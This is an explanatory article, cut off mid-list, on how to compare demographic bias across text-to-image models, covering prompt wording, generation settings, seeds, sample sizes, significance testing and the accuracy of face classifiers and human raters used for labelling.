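# Comparing bias across text-to-image models on identical prompts

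## The image generators and the kinds of bias compared

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Someone who asks for a surgeon usually doesn't mention gender, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a particular person, and different models show different people. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a "beautiful portrait" of a surgeon, in the style of a realistic photograph, and generated 100 images with each. All 100 images from Qwen-Image, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, showed men, compared with 5 of the 100 from FLUX.1-dev, made by the German company Black Forest Labs.

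The size of that gap depends on the wording. When "corporate" replaced "beautiful", FLUX.1-dev showed men in 67% of its images while Qwen-Image stayed at 100%, so the gap shrank from 95 percentage points to 33. Even then, the two models clearly have different defaults, meaning who they show when the prompt doesn't specify gender, race or age.

Researchers compare bias in these defaults by sending identical prompts to several models, labeling the apparent gender, race or age of the people in the images, and comparing each group's share across models. To judge the results, readers need to know what produced the images, and that is harder to establish when a model is accessed through a company's app.

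### From prompt to picture

The open models in most comparisons are diffusion models or close relatives. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists four components of these models: a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoising network and a scheduler.

The tokenizer splits the prompt into words and word fragments, which the text encoder turns into the numbers that steer image generation. Two common encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and T5, a Google language model trained only on text. Larger models often combine several encoders. An encoder learns associations from its training data, so its numbers for "surgeon" may be closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman" before image generation starts.

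Next the software generates random noise from a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings on the same model should give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. In Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the noise fills a compressed grid (the "latent") rather than a full-size image.

The denoising network takes the noisy grid and the encoded prompt and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The scheduler sets how much of that noise to remove, and the cycle repeats, typically twenty to fifty times. Large shapes settle early and texture late. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow, in which the network estimates the direction from noise towards an image, but the loop is much the same. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers connect individual words to regions of the emerging picture. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) used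 these layers to study gender bias inside the process as well as in the finished image.

At each step, guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. In its standard form the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt (P) and one with an empty prompt (U), and the software combines them:

guided estimate = U + w × (P − U)

Here w is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At w = 1 the formula returns P unchanged. Higher values move the image further towards whatever distinguishes this prompt from no prompt at all, but usually reduce variety; 7.5 is a common choice for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the network associates surgeons with men, a higher w can strengthen that association too. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into the finished picture.

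Gender need not be specified anywhere in this sequence. Training makes some pictures more likely than others for a given prompt, and the seed selects among them. A default is therefore a probability, such as the chance that a given model, prompt and settings produce a picture of a woman. The share of women over many seeds estimates this probability, while one picture of a male surgeon provides almost no information about it.

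This account fits the open models but may fit some commercial ones only loosely. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, a short technical description from Google DeepMind, describes an image model built on Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that handles text as well as pictures. It refers readers to the parent model for architecture and training data.

### The model and the system around it

"Model" in what follows means the trained network, that is, its weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them locally and fix every setting, whether or not the maker has disclosed the training data. A hosted system is a model that users reach through a company's app or API (a connection for other software), together with whatever the company adds on the way in and on the way out. The company can:

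- refuse a request before generation, after checking the text or any uploaded picture;
- rewrite the prompt, so that the model receives different words from those the user typed;
- block a finished image before the user sees it;
- attach a label or an invisible watermark to the images it releases.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three safeguards: a language model checks a request before it reaches the image model, a monitor inspects text and picture inputs, and a final check inspects the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that an earlier release added a "thinking mode", which uses web search and reasoning to turn a basic prompt into a more researched image. The short prompts that auditors favor, such as "a portrait of a surgeon", leave such a system the most detail to fill in.

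*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that OpenAI's DALL-E showed more women than men almost throughout, while Stable Diffusion XL and the related Stable Cascade tended to show more men. Because DALL-E is a hosted system, its surplus of women could come from the network or from a rewritten prompt, and the images alone aren't enough to tell which.

Vandewiele and colleagues left out hosted systems because nobody else could repeat the measurements exactly. Companies conceal their settings and what they add to prompts, and may change either without notice. Excluding these systems gives cleaner evidence about the networks themselves, but it leaves out much of what people use. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI says its image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week.

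Even a downloaded model may come with a filter on its output. Early versions of Stable Diffusion included a "Safety Checker", a filter for sexual images that local users could remove. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) gave Stable Diffusion the captions of real photographs, but could not determine whether captions from pictures of women led it to produce more sexual images or whether the checker was more likely to flag images of women. An auditor who leaves such a filter on measures the model and the filter together.

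### The model families and their current versions

Six families account for most of the names in published comparisons.

| Family | Maker | Versions to know | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI, with research partners on the early versions | 1.5, 2.1, XL, 3, 3.5 | Open weights |
| FLUX | Black Forest Labs | FLUX.1 schnell and dev, FLUX.2, FLUX 3 | Open weights for some versions, hosted access for others |
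| Playground | Playground | v2.5 | Open weights |
| DALL-E and GPT Image | OpenAI | DALL-E 2 and 3, GPT-Image-1 and its successors | Hosted |
| Gemini image models ("Nano Banana") | Google | Nano Banana, Pro, 2, 2.1 | Hosted |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Numbered versions | Hosted |

Some of these models are related. Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept the general design of 1.5 but changed the text encoder, XL is a larger network with two encoders, and 3 and 3.5 moved to rectified flow. Playground v2.5 shares XL's architecture but has different weights, so comparing the two can help separate the effects of architecture and training. The team that launched FLUX.1 in August 2024 had earlier worked on Stable Diffusion and the technique behind it, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Of the two FLUX.1 versions in the table, schnell needs only a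 few denoising steps, and dev needs more.

The commercial model families change quickly. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), dated July, introduced a model that learns jointly from images, video and audio. The company's newest open-weight version, described in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), is a smaller related model with 5.6 billion parameters, released on 15 October. Its newest version overall, described in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), came out on 3 December and offers developers a "fast" and a "quality" mode, so an auditor would have to record which one produced the pictures. OpenAI's latest is Images 2.6, from 4 November, which developers access as two separate models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst.

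Google released the first Nano Banana model in August 2025 and the Pro version that November. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) announced the next generation in February 2026. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google began moving its Google Pics app to version 2.1 on 16 November 2026, in a rollout of up to three days. An audit of a hosted system therefore needs to give the test date as well as the product name, because tests of the app on the 15th and the 20th would have used two different models under the same name.

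Published audits mostly cover older versions than these. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026) analyses 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, including 1.5, XL and 3 Medium, and adds only a preliminary look at GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI had already followed with several newer releases. The eight models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) date from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, Vandewiele and colleagues took five leading open-weight models from a public ranking and added the older Stable Diffusion XL for comparison, but FLUX has since gone through two more generations.

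The older results for images of people don't show a trend that can be extended to the new models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a stronger gender skew in Stable Diffusion XL than in both the older 1.5 and the newer 3 Medium, though the differences are small (effect sizes of 0.050 and 0.126, where 0 means no difference). Vice and colleagues found that general-purpose models became less biased between August 2022 and December 2024. But they prompted 103 models for 100 everyday objects and scored unrequested objects and mismatches with the prompt, which have little to do with gender skew in images of people. A finding about FLUX.1-dev therefore can't be applied to FLUX 3.1 without running the prompts again on the newer model.

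### What the early comparisons asked

Systematic comparisons of the people in generated images date largely from 2023. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) summarises tests by Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, who gave Stable Diffusion and DALL-E ordinary prompts that mentioned traits, occupations or objects. Stable Diffusion's images carried strong stereotypes whether or not the prompt named a group, and DALL-E's did too, in less straightforward ways, despite OpenAI's guardrails. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared two Stable Diffusion versions with DALL-E 2 on prompts for many professions and found that all three under-represented marginalised groups, though to different extents. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reported that captions with neutral words such as "person" or "student" tended to produce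 images of white men. These studies showed that the skews exist and differ between systems, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Three questions that need different prompts

"Bias" in this literature refers to three things: who appears when the prompt names an occupation, who appears when it names only "a person", and how the images depict a group the prompt names.

Occupation prompts, such as the one for a surgeon, lend themselves to comparison with the real workforce. The workforce is one possible reference population, meaning the distribution against which one judges a model's output; equal shares and the world population are others. The choice can decide which model looks worse. Measured against equal shares, Qwen-Image's 100% male surgeons are 50 points above the reference and FLUX.1-dev's 5% are 45 points below it, so the two are nearly tied. If 70% of surgeons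 in some country were men, Qwen-Image would be 30 points above that reference and FLUX.1-dev 65 points below it. The two models differ by 95 points in both cases, so a direct comparison between them can be better supported than a verdict about which is more biased.

The prompt "a person" has no matching workforce to compare against, so the natural reference is the world population or equal shares. Wei and colleagues asked for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person and kept 1,000 faces from each of eight open-weight models. Women made up 3.0% of the faces from Proteus V0.3 and 95.1% of those from SANA 1.5. A model's results on this prompt seem to be a poor guide to its results on occupations. FLUX.1-schnell showed 36.0% women here, whereas in the hospital study its sibling FLUX.1-dev showed women in 77% of surgeon portraits on average over five wordings. The contrast is only suggestive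 because the models and prompt styles differ, but it is reason enough not to use a score on one kind of prompt as a substitute for a score on the other.

When a prompt names a group, counting members of that group is not a useful measure of bias, because nearly every image for "a photo of a woman" should show a woman. The images can still vary in the woman's apparent race, age, clothing and pose. In *Fair Diffusion* (2023), the default Stable Diffusion images for that prompt usually showed women who looked white. Images may also be sexualised, meaning that they stress a person's body or sexual appeal beyond what the prompt asked for. There is no census data on how women dress in portraits, so the useful comparisons are with the same prompt for a man, or with another model on the same prompt. Refusals, which are requests that return no image because a safety measure stopped them, can distort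 these comparisons, since a hosted system that blocks its most revealing images also removes them from the count.

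## Choosing prompts, settings and sample sizes

Models given the same prompt may still run under different conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only about the first 75 tokens of a prompt, while the example code that Black Forest Labs publishes for FLUX.1-schnell allows 256. That code also sets the guidance scale to 0 and uses 4 denoising steps, far below the usual values for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A hosted system may change the prompt before its model receives it. An auditor therefore has to decide what to keep the same across models, and each choice slightly changes what the comparison measures.

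### Wording the prompts

The simplest design uses one template, such as "a photo of a [occupation]", for every model. This takes little effort and gives few clues about gender or race, but the results may hold only for that wording. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) found that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

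A template may also be a poor guide to longer prompts. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from everyday scenes. In a side experiment, they had Stable Diffusion 3 draw the same subjects in a scene and with a "photo of" template, then scored how far the images leaned towards a stereotype. Across 246 subjects, the scene and template scores had a mean squared difference of 0.198, about twice the 0.095 that came from shuffling the labels. However, a language model found a hint of the stereotype or its opposite in 63% of the scenes and only 2% of the templates, which may account for part of the difference. Among subjects whose scenes had no such hint, the difference was smaller but still above the shuffled value (0.167 against 0.097).

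For most audits, several short templates seem a reasonable compromise, with every occupation tested in every template on every model. This crossed design prevents a model from looking more biased merely because it received harder prompts. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used five templates, from "a photo of a…" to "a headshot of a…". *ContextBias* (2026) similarly crossed roles with contexts. Its human labelling study covered 10 roles in 3 contexts on 4 models, with 10 images of each combination.

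Descriptive words in a prompt need checking even when none names a gender. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treated a prompt for "a friendly librarian at a cozy library" as gender-neutral, but Plitsis and colleagues list both "cozy" and "library" among the words associated with pictures of women.

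Adding "portrait" or "photorealistic" to a prompt helps labelling software, which needs a visible face and works less reliably on cartoons. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, prompted for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and still had to discard images, keeping only those with a single, clearly detected face at least 10 pixels from the border. But portraits have their own conventions about who sits for them, and the adjective before "portrait" can matter too, as FLUX.1-dev's surgeons showed. Discarding images can also add bias. If one model tends to draw male surgeons in masks, a face filter removes more of its men. Researchers can expose both problems by running one template with "portrait photo" and one without, and reporting how many images the filter removed from each model.

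Audits usually use English prompts. These suit audits concerned with English-speaking users, but other users may never type them. Translation can also add a gender cue that "doctor" lacks, since German "Arzt" is grammatically masculine and "Ärztin" names a woman. Analysing each language as a separate set of prompts is safer than pooling them.

### The same settings or each maker's settings

*Newer Is Not Fairer* ran all four Stable Diffusion models at one guidance scale, step count and resolution. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, instead followed each maker's recommendations for guidance and steps, though all three of his models drew at 768 × 768 pixels. The values in use differ widely:

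| Model | Guidance scale | Steps | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL, 3 Medium | 7.5 | 30 | *Newer Is Not Fairer* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 7.0 | 28 | Dai and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 50 | Dai and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.5 | 50 | Peinl |
| Dreamshaper XL turbo | 2.0 | 7 | Peinl |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.5 | 4 | Peinl |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0 | 4 | Black Forest Labs (example code) |

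Common settings remove an obvious alternative explanation for a difference, which makes a comparison look fairer, but guidance values aren't always on the same scale. Roos and colleagues write the guidance formula so that 0, rather than 1, leaves the prompted estimate unchanged, so 7.5 under the other convention is 6.5 in theirs. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance value as an input to the network instead of using it to combine two estimates. A common resolution can also suit some models better than others. Stability AI designed Stable Diffusion XL for images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran it at 512 × 512, a quarter of that area. The data can't show how much the unsuitable size contributed to XL's male skew.

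Using each maker's recommended settings comes closer to what users get, but any gap between models then includes the effect of their settings. The exact variant also matters in this design, because makers recommend different values for different variants. In Peinl's results, "SDXL" is Dreamshaper XL turbo, a fine-tuned relative of the standard model, and "SD35" is the Large Turbo variant.

Settings can affect a comparison's conclusions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, where the default is 4, moving the scale between 1 and 5 changed the share of women in an occupation by 15.9 percentage points on average. The effect varied between models. In occupations where most US workers are men, higher guidance increased the male share in 96.2% of the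 cases tested on FLUX.2 and 75.0% on Stable Diffusion 3. In occupations where most are women, it increased the female share in 39.6% and 70.8% of cases, respectively. Raising guidance on both models could therefore widen, close or reverse a gap in gender shares between them.

The number of steps had a smaller effect in the one case that Roos and colleagues measured on a text-to-image model. Men appeared in 94.9% to 98.7% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's lawyer portraits, depending on the number of steps, and their share kept rising after image quality had levelled off. That range is under 4 points, but it takes the share of women from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 77.

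The maker's defaults are the better main setting for an audit of what people actually see. A smaller run at two or three guidance values within each maker's recommended range can then test whether the models' ranking changes. Rahman and colleagues judge a model by its worst gap across a set of guidance scales, which suits a model whose users change the setting often.

### Fixed and free seeds

Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable and allows matched comparisons within one model. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how images generated from the same noise tend to share pose, colours and composition even when the prompts differ. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) trained a classifier that predicted with over 99.9% accuracy which seed had produced an image. An auditor who changes only the prompt or the guidance scale can therefore reuse the seeds and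 compare image pairs with less random variation.

Whether the same seed gives similar images from different models depends on how closely the models are related. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), models trained separately on the same small dataset gave nearly indistinguishable images from the same seed, and early Stable Diffusion checkpoints gave visibly similar ones. There is no reason to expect this across architectures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a grid with 4 values at each position and FLUX from one with 16, so seed 42 produces different noise for each, and the two networks turn that noise into images differently. With a hosted system, the seed may not control the noise at all. Dai and colleagues used their seeds only to vary the calls to GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

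*Newer Is Not Fairer* used the same 20 seeds for every occupation and model, so any quirk of one seed could recur across all 100 prompts. Using a new seed for each image avoids this, and the audit is still repeatable if the auditor keeps the list of seeds.

### How many images

Once somebody has labelled the images, each one either shows a woman or doesn't. If p is the share of women among n independent images, the 95% margin of error is

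margin = 1.96 × sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)

Near 50%, that gives 9.8 points for 100 images and 21.9 points for 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Qwen-Image produced 100 male surgeons out of 100, and the formula would give that result a margin of error of zero, as if a female surgeon were impossible. An exact binomial interval (the Clopper–Pearson method, which Roos and colleagues use) puts the underlying share of men between 96.4% and 100%. For 20 men out of 20, the lower bound is 83.2%.

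A difference between two models is less certain than either share alone. With 100 images each and shares near 50%, the gap has a margin of 13.9 points. To plan a comparison, an auditor picks the smallest gap worth detecting, between shares p₁ and p₂, and calculates

images per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

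| Gap to detect, near 50% | Images needed per model |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 95 |

These numbers apply to each claim separately, so detecting 10-point gaps in each of 20 occupations takes about 7,800 images per model. With 100 images per occupation, *Newer Is Not Fairer* can reliably detect gaps of about 20 points. Peinl generated four images per unmodified prompt and counted the prompts that returned no women, but a model that draws women half the time would return none in 1 of every 16 sets of four.

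### More prompts or more images

The arithmetic above treats images as independent. This holds for images generated from one prompt with a new seed each time, provided the claim concerns only that prompt. Most audits make broader claims, such as how a model depicts professionals in general. For those claims, images from the same prompt are partly redundant, and even a thousand pictures of a firefighter provide very little information about how the model depicts librarians.

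A standard correction from survey statistics puts a number on this:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ measures how much more alike two images from the same prompt are than two from different prompts, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (always the same label). If ρ is 0.2, ten prompts with 100 images each give an effective sample size of about 48 independent images, while 100 prompts with 10 images each give about 357. With only ten prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50, however many images are generated per prompt.

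In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, scores for the same prompt from two seeds correlated at 0.62, and the average of three seeds had a reliability of 0.83, so three images per prompt were enough to rank prompts fairly well. *VisualPrompter* (2025) used over a thousand prompts and found that its results barely changed across five seeds, although it measured how well images matched their prompts rather than who appeared in them. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) instead reduced the number of subjects in its prompt set. Cutting the set to 74 subjects did not change the results, but smaller sets revealed fewer significant differences between models.

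Small differences between models are unreliable even in a large benchmark. Dai and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 twice with different seeds and got average stereotype scores of 3.15 and 3.22 on a scale from 0 to 5. That gap is larger than the 0.055 difference between Stable Diffusion 3 and Nano Banana 2, so the order of those two models is uncertain.

A bootstrap over prompts is a simple way to account for the grouping of images by prompt. The auditor samples prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats, takes all the images both models made for each, and recalculates the gap. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Because the two models' images stay together, a prompt that leads both models to produce men doesn't inflate the uncertainty about the gap. The method needs a few dozen prompts to work well, so five templates are too few.

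The auditor should also choose the prompts before seeing the images. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because Qwen-Image had produced stereotyped images of them. When they regenerated images for a sample of about 300 of these scenes with new seeds, the share that leaned towards the stereotype fell from 86.6% to 61.2%, because the scenes had been selected partly by chance.

### Correcting for many tests

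Eight models form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 20 occupations takes 560 tests. If the models didn't differ, about 28 of the 560 tests would still come out significant at the 5% level.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is instead designed to keep the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. Every result up to the largest k whose p-value is no greater than its threshold counts as significant.

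*Newer Is Not Fairer* applied this procedure to ten tests. Nine results remained significant, which required the ninth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.045. The correction covers only those ten tests, so it does not account for the comparisons a reader makes when scanning the 80 combinations of model and occupation for the most striking one.

### A worked example: GPT-image-1 and Stable Diffusion

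Gupta and Brown end *Newer Is Not Fairer* with a small comparison between OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and the four Stable Diffusion models on five occupations. Men made up 68.5% of the 100 GPT-image-1 images and 84.5% of the 2,000 Stable Diffusion images. They call the effect small because Cramér's V was 0.080.

Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. With two groups and two labels it is sqrt(χ²/N), where N is the total number of images and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what equal shares would produce. For such a table, the same quantity can take a more revealing form:

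V = |p₁ − p₂| × sqrt(f₁ × f₂ / (p × (1 − p)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two groups, p is the share of men among all images, and f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of all images that belong to each group. The product f₁ × f₂ is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are the same size. With 100 images in one group and 2,000 in the other, it is 0.045.

With the stated shares and group sizes, V comes to about 0.09, close to the published 0.080. With equal groups, the same 16-point gap gives

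V = 0.16 × sqrt(0.25 / (0.765 × 0.235)) ≈ 0.19

The unequal design halved the apparent effect, although the models' behaviour stayed the same. An effect size of 0.19 is about halfway between small (0.1) and medium (0.3) by the usual convention. The gap of 16 percentage points is easier to interpret, and its margin of error is about 9 points if one treats the images as independent.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. A hundred images can't produce a share of 68.5%, and the five occupation figures for GPT-image-1 average 70%. Using 70% gives a V of about 0.08 with the actual group sizes and 0.17 with equal ones, so the unequal group sizes still lower V.

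Other features of the design make it harder to attribute the 16-point gap to the models. GPT-image-1 received one template, while the others received five, and its images had twice the width and height. Gupta and Brown also picked the five occupations because they were the most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion results, which favours GPT-image-1 in the comparison. The gap also varies by occupation, from about 28 points for firefighters and 22 for cleaners to under 5 for nurses and none for construction workers, and each figure is based on only 20 GPT-image-1 images.

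A fairer comparison is possible without generating new images. Each Stable Diffusion model also made 20 images per occupation with the template used for GPT-image-1, so restricting the analysis to those would give 100 images from each model with the same prompts. This would not change the choice of occupations or the difference in resolution.

### What to record

Even complete settings may not reproduce every pixel. PyTorch's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the library that runs most open models, warns that results can differ between releases and platforms, and between a computer's main processor and its graphics card, even with identical seeds. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* recommends creating the random noise on the main processor, and it points out that a random generator changes state each time it runs, so the auditor has to reset it for every image. A repeat run should at least give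 the same shares within the margin of error. For that, someone repeating the test needs:

- **Model:** the exact version and variant, including any fine-tuning or "turbo" label, and a checksum of the downloaded weights.
- **Hosted access:** the product, the model identifier, the quality mode, and the date and time of each request. Dai and colleagues, for instance, state that they ran GPT Image 2 at "low" quality.
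- **Prompts:** the full text with punctuation, the language, any negative prompt (a list of things to avoid), and the rewritten prompt if the system returns it.
- **Generation settings:** guidance scale and the formula behind it, number of steps, scheduler, image size and numerical precision.
- **Randomness and software:** the seed of every image, the device that generated the noise, the library versions and the graphics card.
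- **Filters:** whether a safety checker was on, and the rule for discarding images without a usable face.
- **Counts for each prompt:** images requested, returned, refused and discarded. Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the neutral requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, so its average covers an easier set of prompts than the other models' averages do.
- **Analysis plan:** the comparisons chosen in advance, the smallest gap of interest, the correction for multiple tests, and the date on which the auditor fixed them.
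- **Raw results:** the images themselves and one row of labels for each, so that others can relabel them or group them differently.

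## Labelling the people in the images and scoring bias

A person or a program has to label the people in a set of images before anyone can count the women or the white faces. These people don't exist, so they have no gender identity or ancestry, and a label can only record how they look to an observer. The common tools allow two genders and a short list of racial groups. Labelling errors distort a comparison most when they are more frequent for one group or for one model's images.

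### Face classifiers

FairFace and DeepFace are free programs that find a face in an image and estimate its gender, race and age. They run on an auditor's own computer, so labelling 10,000 images takes little more than computing time. Wei and colleagues first tested FairFace on photographs of real people. It matched the recorded gender for 97% of faces and the recorded race, out of four groups, for 90%. It chose the correct age band, out of five, for 73%, and most errors were in a neighbouring band.

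Photographs are an imperfect test for software that will label generated faces. Researchers can also name the group in the prompt, as in "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", and check whether the classifier's label matches. Wei and colleagues did this with 40,000 images from their eight models. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, did it with 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They also tested CLIP, which can classify an image by picking the written description that fits it best.

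| Classifier | Gender (Wei and colleagues) | Gender (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön) | Race, four groups (Wei and colleagues) | Race, four groups (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.2% | 99.7% | 87.9% | 95.7% |
| DeepFace | 81.3% | 92.7% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| CLIP | not tested | 99.9% | not tested | 95.3% |

FairFace did better than DeepFace on every measure. In the larger test, DeepFace mislabelled the gender of nearly one face in five and assigned the right age band to 37% of images, compared with 71% for FairFace.

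In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label the images. One of them reviewed 50 random images and agreed with its gender label on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from 86% to 99.5%. The review is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are for women, because DeepFace had labelled about three quarters of the Stable Diffusion images as men, so a random 50 would include only about a dozen labelled as women. They also used a setting that lets DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face.

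Race is harder to label, and the results depend on the list of groups. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces because earlier work had found that classifiers confuse them with other groups, which probably helps explain their higher scores. CLIP's 95.3% may not hold for other images, since *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), by the same two researchers, found that CLIP labelled race poorly on a different set of images.

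Wei and colleagues merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into one group, "Others", after FairFace did poorly on Latino and Indian faces in real photographs. They then showed 300 generated faces to 19 people. The raters identified 89% to 97% of the white, Black and Asian faces, but called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. Some of that confusion may come from the image generators, because Hunyuan-DiT and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew Latino-looking faces for "Indian" prompts. Merging the groups gives steadier numbers, but a model that shows many Latino faces and no Indian ones can then get the same score as one that shows both.

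Average accuracy can also hide errors on one group. When Wei and colleagues added emotions to the prompts, FairFace correctly labelled only 70% to 80% of the faces prompted as white, although it almost never labelled Asian faces as white. Missing that many white faces would, on its own, make an audit understate the share of white faces in a model's output.

### Vision-language models and human raters

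A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture. It can use hair, clothing and setting when the face is hidden, but each image requires an API call or time on a large computer. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used an automated judge made by the author's company, Aymara, to decide whether each person was a man. It agreed with one human rater on 135 of 140 images. Most disagreements involved ambiguous cues such as an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess. With a yes-or-no question, an unclear figure that the judge doesn't label as a man is counted as a woman. The results could therefore understate the share of men in images from a model that draws more surgeons in masks.

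These judges are less reliable when the question goes beyond visible traits. Dai and colleagues compared the stereotype scores of two vision-language models with human scores. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age together, but only 0.51 and 0.60 for the other categories. Even within the visible categories, individual scores could differ widely. People gave one picture of a golf-cart driver 4.25 out of 5 for stereotyping, while the model Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

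Paid raters cost more and limit what a study can cover. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) recruited 192 people through the survey site Prolific and collected six ratings per image, which would come to 2,160 ratings for the 360 images it generated with each model. It left out images of Asian and Latina girls because of the cost. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) used three raters per video, took the majority label and let raters choose "Other" or "Can't answer". Without such an option, raters have to guess, and their own stereotypes can affect the results, for example if they assume that a masked surgeon is a man.

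Human raters often disagree about race. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two coders agreed on the gender of every figure but on the race of only 68%, and the researchers dropped race from their analysis. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For age, the coders agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38. They labelled 88% of the figures "20–30", and two coders who chose that label almost every time would agree often without looking closely. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 82%. High percentage agreement is therefore weak evidence of good labels when nearly everyone falls in one group.

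Adding more raters won't necessarily resolve disagreements about race labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a large collection of web images, compared its race classifier with two human annotators on 648 images. The annotators and the classifier confused mostly the same groups.

The easiest human check is for the authors to label the images themselves, which takes an afternoon for a few hundred images. But an author usually knows which model made an image and what result would be interesting, which could bias the labels, and one labeller alone can't show how much people would disagree. Shuffling the images, hiding the model names and having a second person label them independently would address much of this.

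### When errors differ between models

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, worked out how labelling errors change a measured share. If p is the true share of women, F the fraction of women that the classifier labels as women, and M the fraction of men that it labels as men, then on average

measured share = p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − M)

Even small labelling errors can distort a bias score. Teo and colleagues had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images. For the prompt "a photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the images showed women, but CLIP labelled 20.3% as women despite an average accuracy of 98.7%. Most of the images showed men, so the 2.5% of men that CLIP mislabelled as women far outnumbered the women it mislabelled as men.

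Suppose that two models both show women in exactly half of their images. The classifier recognises 99% of the men from either model. It recognises 98% of the women from model A but only 80% of those from model B, perhaps because B shows more of them in helmets. The measured shares of women are then 49.5% for A and 40.5% for B. This 9-point gap comes entirely from labelling errors, and generating more images would only make it look more certain.

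If F and M are the same for both models, errors can't create a gap, but they shrink a real one:

measured gap = (F + M − 1) × true gap

With F at 80% and M at 99%, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 15.8.

An auditor can test for uneven errors in four steps:

1. Write versions of the audit's own prompts that name each group, such as "a photo of a female firefighter" and "a photo of a male firefighter".
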